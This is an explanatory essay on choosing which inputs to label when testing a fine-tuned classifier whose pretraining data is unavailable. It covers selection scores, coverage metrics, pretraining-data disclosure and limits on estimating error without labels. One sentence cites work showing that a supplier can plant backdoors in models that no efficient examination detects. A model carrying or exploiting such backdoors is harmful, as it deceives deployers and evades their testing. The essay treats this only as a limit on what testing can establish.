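# Finding failures in a fine-tuned model without its pretraining data

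## The tester's position and why the pretraining data is missing

Developers usually build image classifiers and language models in two stages. In pretraining, one organisation trains a neural network on a very large body of data. In fine-tuning, another organisation continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples from its own task. This saves money because much of what the task requires, such as the ability to pick out edges and textures in a picture, is already in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second organisation gets those weights but seldom gets the data that produced them.

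The missing pretraining data becomes a problem when someone has to test the fine-tuned model. Several families of testing methods start from the training data, on the reasoning that a model is more likely to fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on. A deployer who fine-tuned a downloaded model has only the fine-tuning data, which is the last and smallest part of that training data. Checking outputs by hand is also slow and expensive, so the tester needs a way to choose which inputs to check.

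Suppose a hospital downloads an image classifier and fine-tunes it on 5,000 of its own chest scans, each labelled by its radiologists as no finding, pneumonia, or fluid around the lungs. Before using the model, the hospital collects another 10,000 unlabelled scans from its wards. It can pay for only 100 labels, so it has to choose which 100 scans the radiologist should read.

The hospital received the pretrained model and trained it further to produce the fine-tuned model, which is the one under test. The 5,000 labelled scans are the fine-tuning data, the 10,000 unlabelled scans are the test pool, and the 100 labels the hospital can obtain are the label budget. A failure is an input on which the fine-tuned model's output is wrong by the agreed standard, here the radiologist's reading. To choose which scans to label, the hospital needs a selection score, a number it can compute for every scan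 without the true label and use to rank the pool. The radiologist then reads the top 100.

Many selection scores start from the last step of the classifier's computation. For each scan, the network produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and −1 for the three classes become probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the classifier's answer is the first class. Logits of 12, 11 and 9 give exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A tester who can read the logits therefore has more information than one who can read only the probabilities, and a tester who gets only the name of the winning class has the least.

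### Three goals for the same hundred labels

Suppose the model is wrong on 400 of the 10,000 scans. The hospital does not know this number, and how it should use its budget depends on what it wants to learn.

The tester may want to find as many failures as possible, to add to the next round of training or to show the supplier. Choosing 100 scans at random would find about four failures, while choosing them with a good selection score might find 70.

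The hospital may instead want failures of different kinds. If all 70 came from one portable scanner that blurs its images in the same way, the hospital would have paid 70 times to learn about one fault, and 20 failures with five separate causes might be worth more. Ranking by a score makes this kind of repetition more likely, because near-identical scans get near-identical scores and appear next to each other in the list.

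The goal may instead be to estimate the failure rate, which a safety committee is likely to ask for. A good selection score can then mislead a tester who takes its result at face value. If the model gets 70 of 100 chosen scans wrong, that doesn't mean its failure rate is 70%, because the score chose scans that looked doubtful. A random sample of 100 scans does support an estimate, though an imprecise one, since four failures would be compatible with true rates from roughly 1% to 10%.

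These goals conflict, and a method that is excellent for one can be useless for another. In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) select inputs by comparing the fine-tuned model with its pretrained version. They aim for the first goal, finding as many misclassified inputs as possible within a small budget. Their formal problem statement closely matches the hospital's position: a small labelled set from the new setting, a large unlabelled pool from the same setting, and an expert with little time. They also assume that the fine-tuned model is more accurate on the new inputs than the pretrained one was.

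### Two things called pretraining data

The phrase "pretraining data" covers two quite different objects, and evidence about one does not transfer automatically to the other.

In software-testing experiments, the pretraining data is often a labelled set for the same task as the fine-tuning data. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues trained small and medium-sized networks on standard image collections such as MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and Cifar-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes). They then fine-tuned each network on versions of the same images corrupted by added noise, altered brightness or heavy compression. The fine-tuning sets were smaller, from 6,000 images for the digits to 20,000 for Cifar-100, but the classes stayed the same.

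Most deployers now start from foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks pretrained on a vast corpus of web pages, books, code and captioned photographs. This corpus was not assembled with pneumonia in mind, so it has no labels for the hospital's task, and most of it is unrelated to chests.

When the pretrained and fine-tuned models perform the same task, both produce a logit for every relevant class, so a tester can run them on one scan and subtract the results class by class. A difference between two models' outputs on the same input is called a disagreement, and here it means that fine-tuning changed the output. But a network pretrained on everyday photographs has no output for pneumonia. The hospital replaces its last layer with a new one that starts from random numbers, so there is no earlier diagnosis to compare with. The tester can only compare the patterns of activity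 inside the networks, which are harder to interpret.

The two cases also differ in the labels available. In the same-task case, the original developer may release a source test set, which is labelled test data from the original setting, even while keeping the training data private. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues filter the source test set for images that resemble the new setting and use them as extra labelled examples. A general corpus has no equivalent, because its captions and neighbouring words don't provide diagnoses.

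An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data in some reference distribution, so the term means little unless that distribution is specified. A scan from a new type of machine may be far from the hospital's 5,000 fine-tuning scans yet close to many images in the pretraining corpus. A scan can also be close to the fine-tuning scans but far from the pretraining images. In tests with corrupted digits, the experimenter knows both distributions because they created them, whereas the hospital knows only the distribution of its fine-tuning scans.

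An experiment on noisy digits gives a hospital fairly direct evidence if it downloaded another hospital's pneumonia classifier and adapted it to its own scanners. The evidence is much weaker if the hospital started from a network pretrained on the open web, which is the more common case where foundation models are the starting point.

### What a deployer may hold

Testers differ a great deal in what they have on their disks. Six items matter.

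| Item | What the tester can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the fine-tuned model | Read logits, probabilities and internal activations for any input | Deployers who ran the training themselves |
| Fine-tuning data | Measure how far a new input lies from labelled examples of the task | Deployers who supplied the data; seldom those who downloaded a model that somebody else fine-tuned |
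| Weights of the pretrained model | Compare behaviour before and after fine-tuning | Anyone who started from an open-weight model |
| Source test set | Add labelled examples from the original setting | Users of models built on public benchmarks; rarely users of foundation models |
| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Follow how the answer to one input changed as training went on | Deployers who thought to save them |
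| An interface that returns only text | Ask again, rephrase, compare answers | Customers of hosted models |

The hospital in the example has the first three items because it ran the fine-tuning. It can also save its own fine-tuning checkpoints, which takes some disk space, but only the original developer could have saved checkpoints from pretraining.

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, the service trains a model, and the customer gets access to the result. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, point out that the party running the training sees every run, including the discarded ones, while the customer sees a single model. Their examples include a hospital that reruns a published training setup on its own patients' records.

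Someone who downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned is in between, because they can often learn how the model was trained and what one copy of it scored, but almost never the results of sister runs, which would have shown where equally good models disagree. In October 2026 Choi and colleagues examined the model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany released models, of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They took the 100 most downloaded and drew 200 at random from the next 4,900. In the random group, 65% of the cards listed the training settings, 56% gave the random seed, and 73% reported some evaluation score, but only three cards (1.5%) reported results from more than one training run. Among the 100 most downloaded models, only 34% of the cards listed the settings, partly because many of these models use their own card formats.

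A tester who did not do the fine-tuning may have trouble identifying the pretrained model, let alone its data. Of the 1.92 million models in the initial Hugging Face collection of *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% have a tag naming their base model and 7.1% have a tag naming any training dataset. These shares understate what a careful reader could find out. Some models have no base model to name, some publishers put the information in the text of the model card instead of a tag, and more than nine in ten of the models have no likes, so many are presumably abandoned experiments.

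### How much developers disclose about pretraining data

The companies that train foundation models publish little about what went into them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies against 100 disclosure requirements. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, though part of the fall comes from stricter requirements and the addition of new companies. Five of the requirements concern the properties of the training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether the description would let an outsider rebuild it. Companies met 15% of these on average, the lowest figure for any topic in the index, and eight of the thirteen met none. Those that did disclose something usually disclosed the size.

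Developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little about its training data. Five of the thirteen flagship models had downloadable weights, but three of their five developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) each met only one of the five data requirements.

A later audit, Islam and Zaman's *What Carries Forward?* (2026), covers open models in more detail. It applied 24 requirements about pretraining from the same index to 41 language model releases, with a cutoff at the end of August 2026. Of the 27 releases with open weights but otherwise limited materials, 23 stated how much data went in. Five explained how the developer acquired it, two gave the mix of languages, and none gave the mix of subject areas or enough detail for an outsider to replicate the data. Disclosure has not improved over time either. From one release to the next within a model family, the score fell in eleven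 cases, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the proportion of each, but the reports for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have no equivalent list.

Fourteen of the 41 releases, including the OLMo and Marin models, did come with training code and enough information about the data for an outsider to reproduce it. A deployer who cares about testing might reasonably choose one of them for that reason. The models that most people download don't come with this much information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none of them came with the account of the data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

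Wan and colleagues point to copyright litigation as a reason developers do not disclose their pretraining data, since plaintiffs could use a detailed list of sources against them. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. But litigation cannot fully explain the reluctance, because IBM met all of the index's data requirements in the same legal climate. Much of the secrecy is a choice, which matters to testers because a large customer can ask for information that a developer is merely reluctant to give.

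The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". The first section gives general information about the provider, the model and the types of data. The second lists the data sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, scraped web content, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The third explains how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the requirement took effect.

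*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search that had found five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. That count predates enforcement, so it is weak evidence about compliance since then. The purpose of the form is a more lasting limit. The Act's preamble calls for a summary "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" because it is meant for people with rights to enforce, such as authors and publishers, and not for testers.

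### Why a summary cannot replace the data

If the hospital's supplier fills in the form completely and honestly, the hospital might learn that the pretraining data consisted of several large public image collections, a licensed photo archive and a crawl of the open web. What could the hospital compute from this information?

Knowing only that the pretraining data was, say, "a crawl of the open web" helps the tester very little. One family of relevant scores, surprise scores, measures how far an input's internal activations lie from those of a reference set, the stored examples used to judge familiarity. The tester passes every reference example through the network and records the activity of some internal layer as a list of numbers, perhaps a few hundred long. The tester then does the same for a new scan and measures the distance from its list to the nearest stored lists, or estimates how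 densely the stored lists cluster around it. A description of the dataset provides no individual examples to pass through the network, so the tester cannot compute these scores from it.

The calculation still fails if the developer names the source more precisely. Anyone can access Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, but as Islam and Zaman note, a developer who names it has not disclosed which pages they selected or how they transformed them. A tester who downloads a sample of the archive is therefore creating their own reference set. It may be a useful stand-in for the training data, but the tester can't tell how far it differs from that data.

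A developer can disclose its data sources without giving access to the data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, uses one label for models with no information on their data, another for vague descriptions such as "web data", and a third for models whose developers list every source in detail but whose sources are proprietary. A tester is barely better off with the third kind than with the first, because the data is still unavailable.

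A statistical summary of the model's activations on its pretraining data would help testers more. One common surprise score, based on the Mahalanobis distance, compares an input's activations with the average of these reference activations and accounts for how they vary together. It needs only their mean and covariance matrix. A developer could compute both once and publish them with the weights, without releasing any image or sentence from the corpus, but the European form has no field for such statistics. With them, testers could compute the score without the pretraining data, though whether it would find many failures in a fine-tuned model is an empirical question.

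The existing summaries can give a human planner a hint, but they don't rank the 10,000 scans. If the list of sources contains no medical images, the hospital has a reason to distrust the network on scans that also differ from its own 5,000, and it might set aside part of its budget for those scans.

### Measuring how good a selection was

To compare selection methods, researchers need a measure that respects the budget. The one that fits the hospital best is Test Relative Coverage (TRC):

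TRC = failures found ÷ the smaller of (label budget, failures in the pool)

With 400 failures among the 10,000 scans and a budget of 100, the score is the number of failures found divided by 100, the smaller of the budget and the failure count. A method that finds 70 failures scores 0.70, while random choice finds about 4 and scores about 0.04. With a budget of 1,000, the divisor would be 400, so a method that found 300 failures would score 0.75, and random choice, which would find about 40, would score about 0.10.

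Dividing by the smaller of the two numbers avoids penalizing a method for a small budget. If the formula always divided by all 400 failures, a perfect choice of 100 scans would score only 0.25. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues explain how the same rule shapes TRC curves. As the budget grows, the score tends to fall at first because the method selects its surest picks early. The score rises once the budget exceeds the number of failures, and it reaches 1 when the tester labels everything.

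With a TRC of 0.70, the hospital's tester has found 17.5% of the failures (70 of 400), not 70%, and the other 330 are still in the pool. Random choice also scores higher on a worse model. As long as the budget is below the number of failures, its TRC equals the failure rate, so it would reach 0.40 on a model that gets 40% of scans wrong. A method's TRC therefore means little without the random figure next to it. TRC also measures only the first of the hospital's possible goals, because 70 blurred images from the same portable scanner count for as much as 70 unrelated faults.

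Outside an experiment, the tester usually cannot compute TRC with certainty, because it depends on the number of failures in the pool. Researchers can, because they already have the labels for their pools and only treat them as unknown during the experiment. The hospital can compute TRC if it is confident that the pool contains at least 100 failures, since TRC is then the share of its 100 labels that turned out to be failures.

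The average percentage of faults detected (APFD), an older measure from ordinary software testing, scores a whole ordered list by how early the failures appear. For *n* inputs with *m* failures, APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) / (*n* × *m*) + 1/(2*n*). A random order scores 0.5 on average, and an order with every failure at the front scores close to 1.

APFD suits a team that will eventually run every test and wants to find failures early. The hospital will never get past position 100, so APFD over the full list depends mostly on the order of scans that nobody will read. Computing it over only the first 100 scans is worse, because the number of failures in the formula then differs from one method to the next. A method that puts one failure in first place and finds no others would have an APFD of 0.995 over those 100 scans, while a method that finds 70 failures and puts them in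 the first 70 places would have an APFD of 0.65.

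## What can be proved about finding errors without labels

A selection score helps only if the inputs it ranks highest tend to be failures. Whether they are depends on the true labels, which the tester does not have, so no calculation can guarantee that a score will help without some assumption about those labels.

Suppose the hospital has a second fine-tuned classifier, which labels lung nodules benign or malignant. On 100 new scans, it answers "benign" with 90% confidence every time. In one case, 10 of these nodules are malignant, so the model is wrong on 10 scans. In another, 60 are malignant, so it is wrong on 60. The scans are identical in both cases, and so is everything the hospital can compute from them, including the logits, the internal activations, and the outputs of the pretrained model and every saved checkpoint. Only the biopsy results differ, and the hospital doesn't have them.

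Any estimate of the failure rate from these materials is the same in both worlds. An estimate of 10% is correct in the first world but 50 percentage points too low in the second. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 35%, is off by 25 points in both. Another million unlabelled scans would not help, since they could also look the same in both worlds.

Choosing which scans to label has the same problem. If the hospital can label only 10 scans, a given score selects the same 10 in both worlds. The hospital cannot rule out that every malignant nodule is among the other 90, in which case labelling those 10 finds none of them. If every placement of the failures were equally likely, choosing by any score would find as many on average as choosing at random. Choosing by score does better than choosing at random only when the failures follow a pattern that the score matches, and the hospital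 cannot confirm this from unlabelled scans.

A few labels distinguish the two worlds. Biopsies on 10 randomly chosen nodules would find about one malignancy in the first world and about six in the second. By Hoeffding's inequality, labeling 185 randomly chosen cases from a large pool is enough to estimate any model's failure rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). They assume a tester who has far more information than the hospital. This tester knows the full distribution of inputs and labels in the source setting, *p*ₛ(*x*, *y*), and the full distribution of inputs in deployment, *p*ₜ(*x*), but doesn't know *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label for a given input in deployment. Without assumptions about the classifier, the tester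 can determine its accuracy in deployment if and only if the known distributions, together with any assumptions about the shift, leave exactly one possible *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*).

One direction of the proof is simple, because a tester who knows the labelling rule can calculate the error. For the other direction, suppose the tester's information is consistent with two rules that differ on some inputs that occur in deployment. Take a two-class classifier that answers 0 wherever the first rule makes label 1 more likely than the second rule does, and answers 1 wherever the first rule makes it less likely. This classifier has a strictly higher error under the first rule, but the tester's information is the same under both. A model that was not constructed to make the errors differ might have the same error under both rules, but a tester without labels cannot know whether it does.

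This is a worst-case result, so confidence can still be a useful guide in practice, though this isn't guaranteed. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar theorem and describes self-evaluation without labels as providing "exactly zero information about calibration". But in its tests of three language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, higher confidence went with higher accuracy (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.95).

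### How much the missing pretraining data matters

If the pretraining corpus consists of web photographs, both nodule worlds remain possible even if the supplier gives the hospital the entire corpus, because it contains no biopsy results. Wang proves a related limit for auditors who know a model's weights, training algorithm and training data. With *m* fresh labels and a failure rate of ε, their error in estimating the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy is still at least of the order of √(ε/*m*), unless their knowledge narrows the range of possible gaps. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant some faults that no efficient examination of the model will detect.

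Pretraining data with labels for the same task is more useful, but only under an assumption, usually covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between two settings, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same (*p*ₛ(*y*|*x*) = *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*)). Garg and colleagues' version also requires every kind of input in deployment to occur in the source setting.

Suppose the hospital's 5,000 fine-tuning scans all came from fixed machines, and its wards have just started using a portable one. Pretraining data from another hospital that included portable scans with diagnoses would let the tester infer errors on the new scans too, but only if the two sets of portable scans were similar and both hospitals defined pneumonia in the same way. If the other hospital counted suspected cases as pneumonia and this one does not, the tester would mark correct answers as failures.

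Labels that the model was trained on also make a poor test, because the model may have memorised them. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) considers an evaluator who has only labelled examples that may have been used in training, plus the model's answers to them. This evaluator can assess the model accurately only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up nearly all of the deployment distribution. That may be true of a transit chatbot, where many people ask the price of a monthly pass, but chest scans do not repeat. A source test set that was never used in training could therefore be more useful to the hospital than the pretraining data.

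Under covariate shift, a tester can turn errors on labelled source data into an estimate for the new setting by density-ratio weighting. Each labelled input gets the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*)/*p*ₛ(*x*), which is how much more common such inputs are in deployment than in the source. The estimated failure rate is the weighted average of the errors:

error in deployment = average over source data of *w*(*x*) × [1 if the model is wrong on *x*, otherwise 0]

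Suppose the hospital kept some labelled scans out of fine-tuning, half of them with pneumonia. A shadow appears on 80% of the pneumonia scans and 10% of the healthy ones, so 45% of the labelled scans have a shadow. Suppose also that only 24% of the scans in the new pool have one, and that the model answers "pneumonia" exactly when it detects a shadow. Shadowed scans get a weight of 0.24/0.45, or about 0.53, and clear scans get 0.76/0.55, or about 1.38. The model is wrong on healthy scans with a shadow, which make up 5% of the labelled set, and on pneumonia scans without one, which make up 10%. The estimated error rate on the new pool is therefore 5% × 0.53 + 10% × 1.38, or about 16.5%.

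The drop in shadows could also come from label shift, where the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. If pneumonia fell from 50% to 20% of patients, the share of scans with a shadow would also be 24%.

| | Labelled scans | New pool under covariate shift | New pool under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with a shadow | 45% | 24% | 24% |
| Patients with pneumonia | 50% | 35% | 20% |
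| Model wrong on shadowed scans | 11% | 11% | 33% |
| Model wrong on clear scans | 18% | 18% | 5% |
| Model wrong overall | 15% | 16.5% | 12% |

The radiologist should read clear scans first under covariate shift, but shadowed scans first under label shift. Garg and colleagues conclude more generally that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. According to *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Outside knowledge may help, for instance if the hospital knows that the winter flu season has just ended.

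The hospital can calculate these weights against its own labelled scans, but not against the unseen pretraining data. Methods for estimating a density ratio, such as those in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), use samples from both settings. A common approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart and convert its odds into a ratio, which the hospital can't do without pretraining samples. Even a complete list of the pretraining inputs would not be enough, because the formula also depends on which of them the model gets wrong.

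The estimate can still be unreliable even with both sets. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that large ratios inflate the estimate's variance in finite samples. If 10 of 1,000 labelled scans came from the portable machine but 20% of the pool did, each of those 10 would get a weight of about 20, and a single error among them would add 2 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. If the labelled set had no portable scans, there would be none to weight. Suitable labelled pretraining data could help the tester mainly by filling such gaps.

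### When disagreement equals error

Another way to get a failure rate without labels is to assume calibration. A model is calibrated on a set of inputs if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence. The nodule classifier is calibrated in the first world and badly miscalibrated in the second. If the hospital knew the classifier was calibrated, it could put the failure rate at 10%, though it still could not tell which 10 scans were wrong.

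When the same network is trained many times with different random seeds, the share of runs that choose a class can be treated as the ensemble's confidence in that class. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* that if this ensemble is calibrated for every class, the expected disagreement between two independent runs equals the expected error of one run.

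The proof is short for two classes. If 70% of the runs call each of 100 nodules benign, two random runs disagree on a given nodule with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so they disagree on 42 nodules on average. Calibration means that 70 of the nodules are benign. On average, a run gets 30% of those wrong, which is 21, and 70% of the 30 malignant ones wrong, which is another 21, for a total of 42 errors. The same calculation works at every level of confidence, so the average number of disagreements equals the average number of errors over the whole pool. Without calibration, two models that are each wrong on a share ε of inputs can disagree on any share from 0 to 2ε.

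The theorem has several conditions:

- The two models must come from independent runs of the same training procedure.
- The ensemble must be calibrated on the deployment inputs. Calibration on the fine-tuning data is not enough. If the ensemble is somewhat miscalibrated, the gap between disagreement and error can be as large as the calibration error, which Jiang and colleagues add up over all classes.
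- The equality holds on average over training runs and over the pool. It does not mean that a particular input on which two runs disagree is a failure.

Jiang and colleagues found that single pairs of networks often come close to the equality anyway. In one set of image experiments, disagreement was 30.7% and error was 33.7%. The calibration condition is harder to rely on. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) call the approach circular because checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was meant to do without, a problem that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge among their caveats. Kirsch and Gal also found that ensembles are less calibrated where their members disagree more, which is where a tester most needs the estimate.

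A pretrained model and its fine-tuned descendant do not meet the first condition. Kirsch and Gal's version of the proof requires the two models' predictions for a given input to be independent and to follow the same distribution. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the fine-tuned model's answers depend on the pretrained model's. The two models also come from different training procedures, so their answers need not follow the same distribution.

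Suppose the pretrained model is wrong on 30 of 100 scans, and fine-tuning corrects 25 of these and changes nothing else. The two models disagree on 25 scans, but the fine-tuned model is wrong on only 5, and the models agree on all 5. A tester who labelled only the disagreements would therefore find no failures. Real fine-tuning also introduces new errors, and only experiments can show how often a disagreement reveals one.

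The hospital could come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions by fine-tuning the same pretrained model twice with different seeds. The two runs are independent given that pretrained model, but they inherit the same flaws from it, which makes calibration harder to assume. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) gives an extreme hypothetical in which a bad pretrained model leads every fine-tuned copy to the wrong answer. On a two-class task, those copies would agree perfectly.

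### Assumptions that can stand in for labels

Comparing models' outputs does not reveal errors the models share. If each model's numerical output is the truth plus an error, subtracting one output from another cancels both the truth and any error that both models make. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves more generally that disagreements among a group of models reveal how their errors differ but not the part those errors have in common.

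Checking a model's answers for contradictions can reveal some of the remaining errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give two language models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error, and nobody has to check the arithmetic. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate at which both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher bound is possible without labels. The bound can be very loose, because the check misses the error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The hospital could try something similar by brightening a scan slightly. If the diagnosis changes, at least one of the two answers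 is wrong, provided that the change in brightness has no bearing on the correct diagnosis.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead assume a limit on how much the true labels disagree with the model in deployment. They train a simple second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on deployment inputs. If the model's error rises no more from source to deployment than its disagreement with the critic does, then its deployment error is at most its source error plus that rise in disagreement, plus a margin for sampling. Apart from the sampling margin, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the main reason to believe either is that the bound held in nearly all of their experiments. The method needs labelled source data, for which the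 hospital's held-back scans would do. It bounds the failure rate but does not rank individual scans.

In some recent theory, a learning algorithm can refuse to produce a model when it detects too much shift. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms of this kind for certain neural networks. When the algorithm does not refuse, its error guarantee includes a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single model of the chosen type could achieve on the source and deployment data. Calculating λ requires deployment labels, so the user has to assume it is small.

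Talwar's results also show that unlabelled data can do little to make up for missing labels. If the evaluator has only labels that training may have used, and these fit more than one labelling rule on the deployment inputs, no number of unlabelled inputs will reduce the evaluator's error to zero in every case. Unlabelled inputs help only once there are enough labels to determine the rule, though training may have used those labels too. Even then, Talwar's method needs rules with a known algebraic structure, and nobody knows of such a structure for pneumonia. One rule that has it is whether an odd number of chosen bits are switched on. The structure lets the evaluator check the model's answers against one another as well as against the labels.

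Fresh labels do not have this problem, but the number needed depends on what the tester wants to guarantee. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a list of plausible labels and must include the true one at a set rate for every class. They prove that source labels and unlimited unlabelled deployment inputs cannot in general determine the shortest lists that meet this requirement. Their remedy is an audit with fresh labels from each class. If a class has too few labels, the procedure adds it to every list, which preserves the guarantee but gives no information about that class. For the hospital's three diagnoses, a 90% inclusion rate and 95% confidence overall, their formula requires at least 46 labelled scans per class to avoid this outcome. The total of 138 scans exceeds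 the hospital's budget of 100. A random draw would have to be larger still, because the hospital cannot select scans by true diagnosis before labelling them.

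## Experiments on scores from the fine-tuned model's own outputs

With 100 labels, the hospital can still find many failures if most of them are among the scans on which the classifier has low confidence. The hospital can compute confidence-based scores from just the fine-tuned model and the test pool, without the pretraining data.

Four common scores are computed from the softmax probabilities. Suppose the chest classifier gives its three diagnoses probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on scan A, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 on scan B.

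| Score | Formula | Scan A | Scan B | Which scan to label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | largest *p*, lowest values first | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Margin | largest *p* − second largest *p*, lowest values first | 0.05 | 0.25 | A |
| Entropy | −Σ *p* ln *p*, highest values first | 0.86 | 1.04 | B |
| DeepGini | 1 − Σ *p*², highest values first | 0.545 | 0.625 | B |

Margin ranks scan A first because its two most likely diagnoses have nearly equal probabilities. DeepGini is the chance that two labels drawn at random according to the model's probabilities differ. Like entropy, it rises as probability spreads over more classes, so both rank scan B first.

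If the probabilities were exactly right, the model would be wrong on half of all scans like A and half of those like B, so it would not matter which ranked higher. Maximum probability would then rank scans by their true chance of failure, and no other score computed from the probabilities could rank them better. The other three scores can do better only if the probabilities are wrong in a way that happens to suit their formulas.

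With two classes, all four scores rank inputs in the same order. If the larger probability is *p*, the margin is 2*p* − 1 and DeepGini is 2*p*(1 − *p*). As *p* rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin rises while DeepGini and entropy fall, so every score puts the inputs with the smallest *p* first. The choice of score therefore makes no difference for the hospital's benign-or-malignant nodule classifier. With more classes, the choice may depend on what the model's interface returns. Maximum probability needs only the top class's probability and margin needs the top two, but entropy and DeepGini need the probabilities of all classes.

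Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, tested 39 ranking methods on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small photographs and film reviews. Each task had a clean test set and a corrupted one, and they repeated the experiments on 100 separately trained networks. On the clean clothing images, the four simple scores had APFDs between 86.0% and 86.4%, compared with about 50% for random order. On the film reviews, which have two classes, all four had the same APFD, 73.52% on clean text and 68.93% on corrupted text.

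More elaborate methods mostly did worse. The best surprise score reached 76.7% on the clothing images and took about 17 minutes, compared with two seconds for the simple scores. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary, also needs only the model and the pool. It did better than DeepGini on corrupted digits (90.6% to 87.8%) but scored much lower on clean film reviews (60.4% to 73.5%). These results made the simple scores a baseline for any new method to beat. But Weiss and Tonella trained their networks for each task instead of fine-tuning someone else's, so their results are only indirect evidence about the hospital's model.

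### Two attempts to improve the probabilities

Later researchers tried to correct the probabilities before computing a score from them. Bao, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, proposed nearest-neighbour smoothing, which averages an input's prediction with those of similar inputs in the test pool:

smoothed prediction = α × the input's own probabilities + (1 − α) × the average probabilities of its *k* nearest neighbours

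The recommended values are *k* = 10 and α = 0.5. The tester can measure similarity using activations from either the model under test or a separate network trained on unlabelled images. Either way, the method needs no labels, and the hospital's 10,000 scans can serve as one another's neighbours.

In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, a network labels a picture of a horse as a bird with 99% confidence. The neighbours they show are all horses, and the network labels each correctly with at least 99% confidence. Averaging the picture's scores equally with those of its neighbours gives "bird" and "horse" about 0.5 each, which moves the picture from near the bottom of the list to near the top. Smoothing also moves some correct answers down. The network labels one aeroplane correctly with only 32% confidence, but it labels the neighbouring aeroplanes correctly with 96% to 99% confidence.

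Across 15 networks on five image datasets, smoothing with the model's own activations raised average APFD by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and smoothing with a separately trained network raised it by 0.6 to 6.1 points. Which of the two worked better varied, and the separate network lowered the score on corrupted clothing images. Smoothing also relies on the neighbours' predictions being correct. If the portable scanner's blur leads the classifier to the same wrong diagnosis on a whole group of scans, the predictions for each scan's neighbours will agree with the error.

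Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FAST*, look for the source of unwarranted confidence inside the network. They found that the internal features that matter least to a network's correct answers can contribute substantially to its confident errors. Their method therefore removes those features and recomputes the probabilities:

1. For each class, collect examples that the network labels correctly with high confidence.
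2. Set one feature in a late layer to zero and measure how much the average confidence in that class falls. Repeat for every feature.
3. Mark the features with the smallest effect as noise, typically 3% to 10% of them.
4. For each new input, switch off the features marked for its predicted class, run the remaining layers again and compute DeepGini or another score from the new probabilities.

FAST needs labelled examples for its first step, in addition to the model and the pool. Chen and colleagues take these examples from the training set. The hospital could use its 5,000 fine-tuning scans, but someone who downloaded a stranger's fine-tuned model might have no suitable examples. The fine-tuning scans may also be a poor guide to which features matter on scans from a new machine.

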